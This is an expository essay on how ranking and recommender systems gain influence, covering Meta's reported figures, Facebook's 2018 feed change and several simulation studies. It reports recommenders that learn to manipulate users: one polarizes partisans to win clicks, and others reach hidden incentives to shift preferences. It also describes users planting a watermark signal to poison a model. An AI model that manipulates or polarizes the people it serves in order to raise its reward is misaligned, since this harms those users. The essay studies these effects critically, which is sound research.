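A firm's performative power also depends on how easily people can leave. Hardt and colleagues study this in a simplified model in which people change something about themselves to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. For example, a video maker might lengthen a video so that the platform will promote it. People will put in effort only up to the benefit the platform offers minus the benefit they could get elsewhere. If promotion is worth 10 to a video maker and the best alternative is worth 7, the video maker will put in at most 3 worth of effort.

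The resulting bound is P ≤ 2L × surplus, where the surplus is that difference and L converts costs into the units used to measure change. With L = 1, the bound is 6 for this video maker and 20 for one with no alternative. The factor of 2 arises because people may already have changed in one direction, and the firm could make them change as far in another. In this model, a firm has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, as feeds do.

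Competition can reduce a firm's performative power to zero. This happens at equilibrium when two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes and everyone picks the better deal, however valuable the service is. Similarly, in economics, two firms selling the same product can drive the price down to cost. The result is unlikely to hold for social media platforms, which are poor substitutes for each other because a user who leaves one usually leaves friends or followers behind.

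### What the measure assumes about the holder

Performative power is defined over a firm's actions, and the ranking system is one of the options the firm chooses among. A high value therefore means that the choice of algorithm affects users a great deal, but it isn't evidence that the firm rather than the software holds the power, because the definition already assumes this.

In the search experiment, for example, the researchers' extension, not Google, swapped the results. Clicks shifted because the order changed, and they would presumably have shifted just as much if Google, a hacker or a software bug had changed it. The experiment is evidence of Google's power only when combined with the fact that Google normally decides the order.

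Given its inputs and trained parameters, a typical ranker produces one particular ranking. Saying that it "could" have produced another means that someone could have trained it differently or given it other data. A measure of the software's own power that replaces the firm's actions with the rankings the software could produce therefore still depends on choices made by someone outside the software.

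Users can also steer an algorithm, and a measure defined over the firm's actions leaves this out. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a model in which a group of users plants a hidden signal in its data, such as a watermark in videos, so that the firm's algorithm learns to associate the signal with an outcome the group wants. If 1 percent of users take part, and the signal otherwise appears in one item in 10,000, the group succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. This result assumes that the firm learns its data perfectly.

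### Accumulation

The argument's conclusion, that systems can accumulate power, is stronger than the claim that they have it. Influence accumulates when it grows over time partly because of earlier influence. To show growth, researchers have to keep the population, the outcome and the alternatives the same across measurements. To show that earlier influence contributed, they have to ask how much growth there would have been with less initial influence.

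Suppose a feed's influence on viewing rises from 7 minutes to 9 in a year. If it would also have risen by 2 minutes had it started at 3, perhaps because broadband reached more homes, then the earlier influence added nothing to the growth. If it would have risen only to about 3.9, then the growth depended on the starting level, and the influence accumulated. This could happen if the extra viewing supplied data that improved the ranking, or revenue that paid for a better app.

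### A storm, a television schedule and an addictive drug

A storm that closes the roads has great influence. If people would stay at home with probability 0.9 during the storm and 0.2 without it, Dahl's formula gives the difference, 0.7. But a storm is not a social actor, has no preferences or interests, and cannot pursue ends, so it holds no power on any of these accounts. Its influence does not accumulate either, because keeping people indoors does not strengthen a storm the way warm water can strengthen a hurricane.

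A television schedule can lead millions of people to watch the news because it comes right after a popular drama. The broadcaster chose the schedule and could choose another, so the broadcaster holds the power and exercises it through the schedule. The influence can accumulate, since a bigger audience brings in more advertising money, which buys better programmes. The broadcaster would probably still hold the power if it adopted a simple ranking system, such as a mechanical rule that gives the best slot to whichever programme had the highest ratings last week.

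Nicotine is the closest of the three to what the argument describes. It changes what people want, as in Lukes's third dimension. Its influence on a smoker can also accumulate, because each cigarette helps build the dependence that makes the next one harder to refuse. Yet nicotine has no preferences, interests or ends, and people who say it has power over smokers do not usually mean that it holds power as a government does. The tobacco company is a much better candidate for holding power. Influence can therefore accumulate, and even reshape desires, without its cause holding any power.

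Retraining and A/B tests keep changing a ranking system according to how users respond, while nicotine's chemistry stays the same whatever smokers do. The claim that a click predictor holds power but nicotine does not probably depends on this difference.

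## How ranking systems gained attention and made producers adapt

A feed's influence over attention accumulates if the attention it already holds helps it gain more. The usual account is a loop in which people who use a feed more leave more records of their behaviour. Training on those records improves its predictions, better predictions keep people in the feed longer, and the ads they see pay for larger models. Public evidence is good for some of these steps and thin for others.

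### From use to better predictions

Platforms log behaviour automatically, so more use produces more data, but the value of the extra data varies. If Ines has already finished a hundred running videos, one more adds little information about her, while her first cookery video may add a lot.

Companies say that more data improves their predictions, but their public claims rarely isolate the effect of data. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li said the company had trained a large model on recommendation data and observed "healthy scaling laws". A scaling law is a regular relation between a model's performance and its size, training data or computing power. PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* relays a claim that a redesign of GEM, Meta's model for ranking ads, doubled the benefit of adding a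 given amount of data and computing power.

Neither claim separates the effect of data from that of other factors. Nor does Li's account of what she called the largest single-release ranking improvement to date on Reels, Instagram's short-video service. The release used a longer history of each user and raised Instagram sessions by 0.15 percent, but it also introduced a new model design and faster computation. To isolate the effect of data, engineers would have to train the same model design twice, once on all the records and once on a random half, and compare the predictions.

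### From better predictions to more use

The evidence is strongest for the step from predictions to use, because platforms can test it by random assignment. In the Instagram experiments described earlier, changes to the ranking formula raised sessions by small but measurable amounts. Kuaishou's engineers credited OneRec with raising time spent by 0.54 percent in the company's main app and 1.24 percent in its lighter version.

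Meta gives investors larger numbers, and all the figures below are its own. Those for the second quarter of 2025 come from Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, and those for the third quarter come from the company's remarks (Meta, 2025). The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a finance site's abridged Chinese translation of that call.

| Quarter | Reported gain | Cause Meta gives | Source |
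|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Time on Facebook up 5%, on Instagram up 6% | Better recommendations | Equibles |
| Q3 2025 | Time on Facebook up 5%, on Threads up 10% | Better recommendations | Meta |
| Q2 2026 | Time on Instagram up by a double-digit percentage in a year | "Largely" better recommendations | Meta |
| Q2 2026 | Video time on Facebook up 9% in a year, and over 10% in the US and Canada | Ranking improvements, for the US and Canada | Meta |
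| Q3 2026 | Time per user up by a double-digit percentage in a year on Instagram, and over 20% on Threads | More relevant, personal and timely posts | 东方财富网 |
| Q3 2026 | Watch time on Instagram Reels up over 4% | One change to ranking | 东方财富网 |
| Q3 2026 | Watch time on Facebook Reels up 1% | A generative model that finds candidate videos | 东方财富网 |

These gains cannot be added together because some compare a whole app with the year before, while others measure one change to one part of an app. Extra time spent watching Reels may also partly replace time the same people would have spent on friends' photos. The annual figures reflect everything else that happened during the year, so they are weaker evidence for the claim about ranking than a randomized test is.

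The gains in the table also don't show how much of the growth came from the data loop. Suppose a new model design raises use by 4 percent, and every 1 percent of extra use supplies enough data to add another 0.2 percent. The original 4 percent then brings 0.8 percent more, which brings 0.16 percent more, and so on, for a total of 4 / (1 − 0.2) = 5 percent. The loop contributes one of those five points, and the engineers' design contributes the other four.

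### From use to revenue and larger models

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) showed people 10 percent more ads than a year earlier, at an average price 14 percent higher. Together, these account for nearly all of its 26 percent growth in revenue, since 1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254. Average daily users rose by only 3 percent, so ads per person rose by about 7 percent. People see more ads if they stay longer or if the company places more ads among the posts, and Meta reports that it adjusted how many it places.

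Ranking probably also contributes to the price. Advertisers pay more when the platform finds people who are likely to buy, and Li named better-performing ads as one cause of the second-quarter price rise, along with a stronger economy and currency movements. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports the company's claim that its AI spending already brings in "substantial incremental advertising revenue". The claim covers feed recommendations and ad targeting together.

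Meta's capital spending rose from $19.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Meta, 2025) to $34.9 billion a year later, about $2.1 billion more than its operations brought in that quarter. The 80 percent increase does not measure investment in ranking, because the same data centres also serve Meta's chatbots, its personal AI agent and the models it sells to businesses.

Executives, rather than training or A/B testing, decide whether advertising revenue is spent on data centres for larger models. AI may take over part of the work that follows. According to 东方财富网, Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that Meta had begun testing whether its Muse Wonder model could improve the company's recommendation and advertising systems on its own.

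### Growth that ranking does not explain

Instagram had more than 400 million monthly users before it began ranking its main feed in 2016. Until then, it showed posts from followed accounts newest first. Smartphones with good cameras, friends who had already joined, and a rich owner in Facebook, which bought the app in 2012, explain that growth better than ranking does.

Each person who joins a platform gives their friends a reason to join, even if the software learns nothing from anyone's behaviour. Economists call this a network effect. The attention a platform already has can therefore cause later growth without any prediction, so evidence that its audience drew in more people does not by itself show that ranking caused the growth.

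Companies can also use one audience to build another. Threads, Meta's text app, had passed 500 million monthly users by July 2026. Zuckerberg attributed part of this growth to the recommendation systems in Meta's other apps, which showed Threads to people likely to be interested. He said Meta would launch more apps in the same way. Ranking contributed to this growth, but Meta decided to build and promote Threads.

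User counts need similar care. Meta's figure of 3.64 billion daily people in September 2026 includes everyone who opened at least one of its apps. Someone who only sent a WhatsApp message counts the same as someone who spent three hours on Reels. Time spent is a closer measure of attention, though companies define and report it differently. Kuaishou reported an average of about 134 minutes a day per daily user for the first quarter of 2025, whereas Meta emphasizes percentage growth in its statements to investors.

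### Posts from accounts people do not follow

The growth of recommended posts from strangers is a clearer sign of ranking's influence. In a feed limited to accounts a person has chosen to follow, the software can only reorder or omit those accounts' posts. When it can draw on everyone's public posts, it picks a few dozen from millions.

Zuckerberg told investors in July 2022 that AI recommendations from accounts people did not follow made up about 15 percent of the content in Facebook's feed. In April 2024 he said recommended posts made up about 30 percent of Facebook's feed and more than half of what people saw on Instagram. These too are company figures, and they measure content rather than time. In November 2025, the judge who ruled on the US government's monopoly case against Meta wrote that posts from friends took up 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of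 the time they spent on Instagram.

The remaining 93 percent on Instagram includes posts from celebrities, shops and newspapers that people follow, as well as recommendations. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) cites Meta reports in which 30 to 40 percent of Facebook feed views in 2021 and 2022 came from sources that users had chosen to follow. The same feed can seem mostly chosen by its user or mostly chosen by software, depending on whether one counts friends, followed pages or strangers.

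The companies decided to shift toward showing strangers' posts, partly in response to TikTok's success with a feed built on recommendations. This greatly widened what ranking could affect. Prediction determines which strangers get an audience, so people who make posts have a reason to care how it works.

### Why producers matter

Suppose the creators on a video app make 100 videos a day, 20 of them about running. Ranking can determine which of the 100 a user named Ines sees. If running videos get more views and creators respond by making 60 a day, ranking has also changed the supply. Ines will then find more running videos even if she switches to a chronological feed, and so will people who have never used the ranked feed. An experiment that gives some users a different ranking misses this effect, because both groups see videos drawn from the same altered supply.

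Any estimate of a platform's performative power should therefore include creators. Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning, in which a platform predicts well by fitting existing behaviour, from steering, in which it does so by making behaviour easier to predict.

For example, suppose a platform has to predict with one number how long people will watch a creator's next video. People have watched half of the creator's videos for 2 minutes and half for 10. The best prediction from these records is 6, with an average squared error of (4² + 4²) / 2 = 16. A prediction of 10 has an average squared error of (8² + 0²) / 2 = 32 on the same records. But suppose predicting 10 leads the platform to promote the creator so much that they start making only videos that people watch for 10 minutes. The error of that prediction then falls to 0.

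Ordinary training on past records would lead to 6, because the records contain no information about how the creator would react. A platform would have to model the reaction or try 10 to discover that it works better. Hardt and colleagues list A/B testing among the ways to do this, but a test that randomizes viewers is poorly suited to measuring creators' reactions. A creator's audience normally includes viewers in both groups, so the creator responds to the mixture and both groups see the result. Large effects on creators could therefore arise without having helped any version win its test.

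### Facebook's 2018 change

The most detailed account of producers adapting to a feed concerns Facebook. In January 2018, Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". It would rank posts higher if they came from friends, family and groups or prompted conversation, and rank posts from businesses, brands and the media lower. They presented the change as good for users' well-being, and Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

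Frances Haugen, a former product manager, later leaked internal documents that showed the weights and a commercial motive. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the documents in a September 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff hoped to reverse this. The new system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a comment that counted as significant. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected.

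With these weights, a recipe that draws 200 likes and 2 significant comments earns 200 + 60 = 260 points. An attack on a politician that draws 40 likes and 10 significant comments earns 40 + 300 = 340, with a quarter as many responses. The formula favours the attack because people write more about it, even though nothing in the formula refers to politics or anger.

In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that his company's most divisive material was doing best, and that this put pressure on staff to make more of it. Political parties in several European countries told Facebook much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the change to Facebook's ranking. Some of the parties that had become more negative said they worried about the long-term effect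 on democracy.

Facebook's researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on political and news content, and that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. Staff proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that its software predicted would be reshared in long chains. Facebook did this for civic and health topics in 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend it if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions.

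The company replied publicly that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. A senior engineer added that people will find ways to exploit any optimization. The company was answering a stronger charge than the parties had made. The feed may have rewarded attacks, as the parties said, even if most of the hostility between them had other causes. But the parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own campaigns, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour.

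Zaman and colleagues offer a way to check these complaints. They asked 1,115 Americans to share the lists of Facebook pages and groups they followed, took a 10 percent sample, and collected 193 million posts from 2012 to 2023. They used a language model to label each English or Spanish post as political or not. They then fitted a statistical model to posting before January 2018 and used it to forecast how posting would have continued without the change.

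In the first year, the political share of posts was 15.5 percent higher than that forecast, and over four years it was 22.1 percent higher. These are relative increases. Political posts made up about 18 percent of what an average user could have seen from followed pages and groups across the whole period, and a 15.5 percent increase would raise that share to about 20.8 percent. The number of political posts hardly changed, so the share must have risen because there were fewer posts of other kinds. For 18 political posts out of 100 to become 20.8 percent of the total, the other posts would have to fall from 82 to about 69, or by roughly 16 percent.

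Zaman and colleagues used data on what pages and groups published, whether or not the feed showed it to anyone. Ranking cannot remove posts from such data, so the shift cannot be explained by their suggestion that the new ranking filtered out non-political posts with little engagement. If the 2018 change caused the shift, it must have led non-political pages to publish less, perhaps because fewer people saw their posts. In that case, the finding is evidence that producers adapted, though in a different way from the politicians who, by the parties' account, wrote angrier posts.

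The first-year estimate is more reliable than the four-year one, which depends on a forecast that runs through a pandemic and a presidential election. The lists also show who people followed when they joined the study, which may differ from who they followed in 2018. Producers did not respond strongly to every change. When Facebook reduced the reach of political content in 2021, the number of political posts fell by only about half a percent, and their share did not measurably change.

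### Users and creators who learn from responses

Ordinary users produce posts too, and they can learn what to write from the likes and shares they receive. William Brady and colleagues tested this in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They measured outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users and found that people who received more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet tended to express more outrage later. The effect from one day to the next was small. In two experiments on a simulated platform, the researchers controlled the feedback, and participants again learned to choose the outraged posts that received more positive feedback.

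This learning can happen in any feed with a like button, including one that shows posts chronologically. Ranking adds to it by determining how many people see a post and can reward it. In Brady and colleagues' Twitter data, users in politically extreme networks responded less to feedback, possibly because outrage was already a habit for them.

Creators who earn money from their posts have a further reason to adapt, and doing so can make their content more varied. Anna Kerkhof's *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (2024) examines a YouTube rule that allowed several ad breaks only in videos of at least ten minutes. When creators became able to use more ad breaks, they grew less likely to copy mainstream content. Because YouTube set the rule, this is evidence more of the company's influence over creators than of the ranking system's.

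Recent changes to Meta's feeds give creators more to adapt to. By July 2026, more than half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed were less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier. A creator who posts daily therefore has more chances to be recommended than one who spends a month on a single video. Meta also uses a language model to assess qualities such as topic and tone in every public post in Instagram's feed and Reels, and its ranking systems can use the results. If a certain tone brings more views, creators may learn to adopt it without knowing why it works.

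Meta may come to depend less on creators. Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that the company's image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to posts from friends and strangers. A platform that generates videos could use its predictions to decide what to make for Ines, without waiting for anyone to notice which videos about running do well.

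## How ranking can change preferences without aiming to

Ranking can change viewers as well as creators. Ines may come to like running videos more because a feed keeps showing them to her, even if nobody at the company planned it. This change may be just a by-product of ranking videos by how likely she is to click on them today. It may also raise the ranker's score, so that training reinforces it, or help one version of the ranker outperform another when the company compares them.

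### Changes that nothing rewards

Suppose a video app recommends one series to Ines each day. She would click on series A with probability 0.52 and on series B with probability 0.50, so a myopic ranker shows her A. Suppose familiarity makes her like a series more, so that each showing adds 0.02 to the probability of her next click on it. After ten showings, the probability for A is 0.52 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.72, while the probability for B is still 0.50 because the app has never shown it.

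Someone who saw only the final numbers would conclude that Ines strongly prefers A, but she would have ended up strongly preferring B if B had started slightly ahead. The ranker would have picked A every day even if the showings had no effect on her, so the growth in her liking for A does not explain its choices. This is side-effect influence, a change in users that ranking causes but that does not help explain why the ranking was selected.

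A ranker with no incentive to change people's preferences also has no incentive to preserve them, so the changes it causes as a side effect can still be large or harmful.

### Changes that training rewards

Now suppose the app trains its ranker to maximize clicks over five days. Ines would click on a cookery series with probability 0.5 every day, which gives 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 expected clicks. She would click on the first episode of a crime serial with probability only 0.4, but seeing it in her feed would get her interested, and she would click on each later episode with probability 0.8. The serial gives 0.4 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.6 expected clicks.

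A myopic ranker would show the cookery series, but a long-horizon ranker optimizing over five days would show the serial with any discount factor above about 0.25.

This is incentivized influence because the change in Ines raises the ranker's score, so training favours it. The influence need not be bad for her, since the same numbers could apply to the first lesson of a language course that she comes to love.

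*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) proposes a test for distinguishing the two kinds of influence. The test compares the ranker that training produces with the one training would produce if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two would ever choose differently in the same situation, the trained ranker "exploits" user tampering. In the first example, both rankers would show series A. In the second, a serial that failed to interest Ines would give only 5 × 0.4 = 2 expected clicks, so the comparison ranker would show the cookery series instead.

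The test as stated is too broad. Suppose Ines gets bored with series A, and each showing lowers her click probability by 0.03. After one showing, the probability falls from 0.52 to 0.49, and a myopic ranker switches to B. If showings had no effect, the ranker would have stayed with A. This difference meets the test, even though the ranker gained nothing by boring her. The test should also require that the change in her preferences itself raises the score.

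Researchers disagree about which kind of influence matters more. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, an essay on AI and human values, treats recommenders as a current example of harmful influence. A researcher who commented on it thought most people worry about incentivized influence, and compared side effects to the way television changed how people produce and consume information. That comparison supports treating the two kinds differently, but it doesn't imply that side effects are small.

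### Changes that help one version win

Companies also choose among rankers, and their choice can reward a change in users that no ranker was trained to cause. Suppose a company tests two myopic rankers that differ only in their weights. Under version 1, the average user clicks on 5.0 videos a day throughout the test. Version 2 happens to show more episodes of long serials. Its average user clicks on 4.8 videos a day in the first week, but develops a taste for serials and clicks on 5.4 a day after that.

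If the test lasts one week, version 1 wins by 5.0 to 4.8. If it lasts three weeks, version 2 wins, because its average is (4.8 + 5.4 + 5.4) / 3 = 5.2. Both rankers estimate only the next click, and the engineers may see only the two averages, but version 2 wins the longer test only because it changed people's tastes.

This influence is a side effect if we consider only the ranker, but it is incentivized if we consider the larger process that includes the test. In reply to the comment, the essay's author likewise says that the right label depends on where one draws the boundary around the optimizer.

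The length of a test limits which changes in taste it can favour. Week-long measurements, such as those at Instagram and Kuaishou, can favour quick changes, but they are likely to miss changes that take months to increase engagement.

Hardt and colleagues describe the general difference between learning and steering by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error after deployment = error on old data + (error on new data − error on old data).

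The new data are what people produce once the platform uses the model. Learning reduces the first part. Steering also accounts for the part in brackets, which is negative when the model makes people easier to predict.

In the earlier example of the video creator, the part in brackets is 0 for a prediction of 6, because the creator does not react to that prediction. For a prediction of 10, it is −32, which more than offsets the worse fit to the old records.

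Retraining on fresh records would not take a platform from 6 to 10. A platform that predicts 6 will get 6 again because the creator is still producing the same mixture, and one that started with 10 would keep getting 10. Retraining can therefore preserve the effects of the previous model, but it does not search for the model with the most favourable effects. An A/B test can do so if it runs until people have reacted, which is why Hardt and colleagues count it as steering.

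They also prove that the best possible steering can reduce error by at most 4KP compared with ordinary training. P is the firm's performative power, and K is the most the error can change per unit of change in the data. If K is 1 and P is 0.5, steering can reduce the error by at most 2. The researcher who commented on the essay objects that this analysis covers only one step, whereas people's values change over many interactions.

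### An experiment on selection

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether selection can reward such changes when each learner is myopic. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, for example when a recommender changes who uses it or what they like. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. They worry that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even though the objective stays the same.

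The training method they studied most is population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best-scoring 20 percent, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still adjusts only to its present score.

In one test, a learner guesses two random numbers that average zero, so its best guesses are 0 and 0. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round, and so can be predicted with certainty. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. Learners trained in the ordinary way kept their guesses close to 0, but those trained with population-based training and a large population often guessed above 0.5.

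A second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

In the experiment, cooperation represents changing the environment to benefit later. A learner that cooperates loses half a point now but gains a full point on the next move. A learner that optimizes only for the present reward should always defect, which is what the experimenters wanted. Ordinary learners did defect, but population-based training often produced cooperators.

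Part of the explanation is that selection depends on rewards over a longer period than each learner's objective covers. Krueger and colleagues found another cause when they removed the selection and used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. They set it to count only the present reward, yet in three of five runs it cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. A learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it records high rewards for cooperation. A learner whose objective counts only the present reward can therefore still act in ways that raise later rewards.

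They then simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and that users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated.

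Some of this extra change could come from better learning, so the experimenters also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those from population-based training caused more change than the ordinary ones above 60 percent accuracy, and less below it. The overall pattern appeared only when the mix of users changed faster than individual users' interests.

A/B testing resembles population-based training because both keep versions that score well, but population-based training also copies the winners' learned parameters many times in a single run. Krueger and colleagues say this gives it more control than methods such as Bayesian optimization, which Instagram uses to tune its ranking weights. Their experiments show that selection can reveal an incentive to change users, but not how often this happens on real platforms.

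### Does maximizing clicks make people predictable?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell claims that click-maximizing algorithms change people's preferences to make them more predictable. The reasoning, as Ashton and Franklin put it in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), is that a recommender is better at predicting what users will do if it makes them more predictable.

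Whether this follows depends on what the system maximizes. If it maximizes the accuracy of its predictions, as the simulated news recommender did, it does equally well with a user who almost never clicks and one who almost always does. The uncertainty about a click with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for both p = 0.05 and p = 0.95. A system that maximizes clicks would do far better with the user who almost always clicks. It would also do better with a user who clicks half the time than with one who almost never clicks, even though uncertainty is much higher for the user who clicks half the time, at 0.25.

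Predictability is more useful when the ranker has to choose among items. Suppose it must show each of three users either a running video or a cookery video, and it cannot tell which one a changeable user prefers on a given day:

| User | Click probabilities | Clicks per video at best |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.8 for running, 0 for cookery | 0.8 |
| Changeable | 0.8 for the day's favourite, 0 for the other | 0.4 |
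| Changeable but keen | 1 for the day's favourite, 0.8 for the other | 0.9 |

Turning the changeable user into the steady one would double clicks, as Russell's claim suggests. But turning the steady user into the keen one would also raise clicks, even though it would make that user's favourite harder to predict. The commenter on the essay gives the same kind of counterexample, in which a person's values keep changing but stay within a range where almost anything the system does earns a high reward.

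A ranker that optimizes only for immediate clicks gets no reward for making Ines easier to predict next month. As the commenter points out, clickbait may get the most clicks today and leave her tastes less predictable later. Ranking might still make people's viewing more alike by accident, for example by showing everyone whatever is already popular.

The essay attributes the pressure towards predictability partly to business, since a firm can make money from behaviour it can predict. In the discussion, its author accepted that this pressure comes from prediction and the economic setting together. Russell's claim therefore holds for a system that can change people, benefits from the change later, and earns more when it can tell what they want, but not for click maximization in general.

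### A simulated political feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a case in which a ranker gains by changing people's politics. They start with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Alice is therefore more likely to click on an article about national politics, but the records the ranker can observe don't show this difference.

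Any realistic model of the feed must therefore include user opinions that the ranker does not observe. Recommendations can change those opinions, and the opinions affect later clicks. In a causal diagram, this creates a path from the recommendation through the user's opinions to the reward. If the ranker can get more reward through that path, user tampering is "learnable", though a particular ranker may still fail to learn it.

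To see whether one would, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing every time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There were five kinds of user:

| User | Click probability, left | Click probability, centre | Click probability, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
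| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

They assumed that seeing a post from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. They based this on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

Under these assumptions, a ranker can get more clicks by annoying people. Showing a strong-left user 30 left-wing posts yields an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that eight right-wing posts raise the user's click probability for left-wing posts to 0.75. Showing those eight posts followed by 22 left-wing posts would then yield an expected 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

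A Q-learning program trained on these users found a strategy of this sort. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, despite their low click rate, and in the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarized in the simulation, and the program mostly showed them what they already liked. The program followed the same three phases when tested on partisan users whose click probabilities had not appeared in training.

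The program had no political goal and no representation of polarization. It stored only how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked.

A much cruder program earned a similar reward by recommending sources at random for the first third of the session, then sticking with whichever had the highest click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on polarizing users even though a safer strategy did about as well. But the comparison also means that the polarization that seemed deliberate brought little extra engagement. The crude program also did some harm, since about a third of its ten or so random recommendations to partisans came from the opposing source.

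Kasirzadeh and Evans rewarded their simulated recommender only for clicks and trained it with a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually. The experiment therefore shows that polarizing users increases clicks under the assumed conditions, but not that the neural networks in commercial rankers would learn to do it. Sparr adapted the idea to study deliberate manipulation, in which a designer directly rewards a ranker for moving people's political beliefs.

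### Comparing a feed with random recommendations

Measuring a harmful change requires some idea of how people would have changed anyway. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use "natural preference shifts" as the comparison. These are the changes people would undergo if items were picked at random, which approximates having no recommender.

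Their simulated users have preferences that correspond to directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is highest when it points in the same direction as the user's preference, and users tend to choose items they value more. If two items are equally common, and one has value 1 and the other value 0, the probability that a user picks the better one is

e^β / (e^β + 1),

where β measures how consistently the user follows their preferences. With β = 1, the probability is 0.73. With β = 4, it is 0.98.

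The experimenters set β to 1 around one point on the circle and to 4 around another. Users near the second point choose more consistently, so a ranker can get more engagement from them. This builds Russell's mechanism into the simulation. Preferences change according to an economic model in which people drift toward preferences that are convenient given what they expect the feed to offer. For example, someone who expects to see only crime serials does better by learning to like them.

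A real platform cannot observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them. It learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each, which recorded only the options shown and the items picked. To forecast the effect of a new ranker, the network estimates a user's current preferences, simulates the next choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats. The method assumes the platform already knows roughly how preferences lead to choices.

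They then trained several rankers and scored each in three ways. The first score is ordinary engagement. The other two measure how much the user would have valued the same chosen items, one with their original preferences and the other with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. If Ines comes to value extreme diet videos at 0.9 but would have valued them at only 0.2 after a random feed, the gap of 0.7 is a warning sign.

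| Score | Myopic ranker | Long-horizon ranker | Penalized long-horizon ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon ranker drove users' preferences toward one spot on the circle and got the most engagement. The myopic ranker pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The penalized ranker, which Carroll and colleagues trained on all three scores, kept their preferences closer to the two comparison paths.

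The long-horizon ranker's total score was 35 percent worse than the myopic one's (6.33 against 9.69), and the myopic one's was 40 percent worse than the penalized one's (9.69 against 16.05). These percentages don't measure the amount of harm. The total gives equal weight to three scores, two of which measure closeness to preferences that the experimenters treat as safe. The percentages also depend on where the scale's zero is set. Adding 10 points to every total would leave the order unchanged but reduce the 35 percent to 17.

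The penalty also lowered the long-horizon ranker's engagement by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which a company would be unlikely to accept voluntarily. When the experimenters used the learned model of users instead of the true one, the penalized and unpenalized versions ranked in the same order, but the learned model overestimated the unpenalized version's total, giving 8.91 instead of 6.33.

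Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon ranker would act on its incentive to manipulate. Krueger and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Evans, also built the possibility of change into their simulated users. Together, these simulations are good evidence that ordinary learning methods can find and use such effects where they exist. Measuring how strongly a feed affects real people's preferences requires field experiments.

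### Removing the incentive

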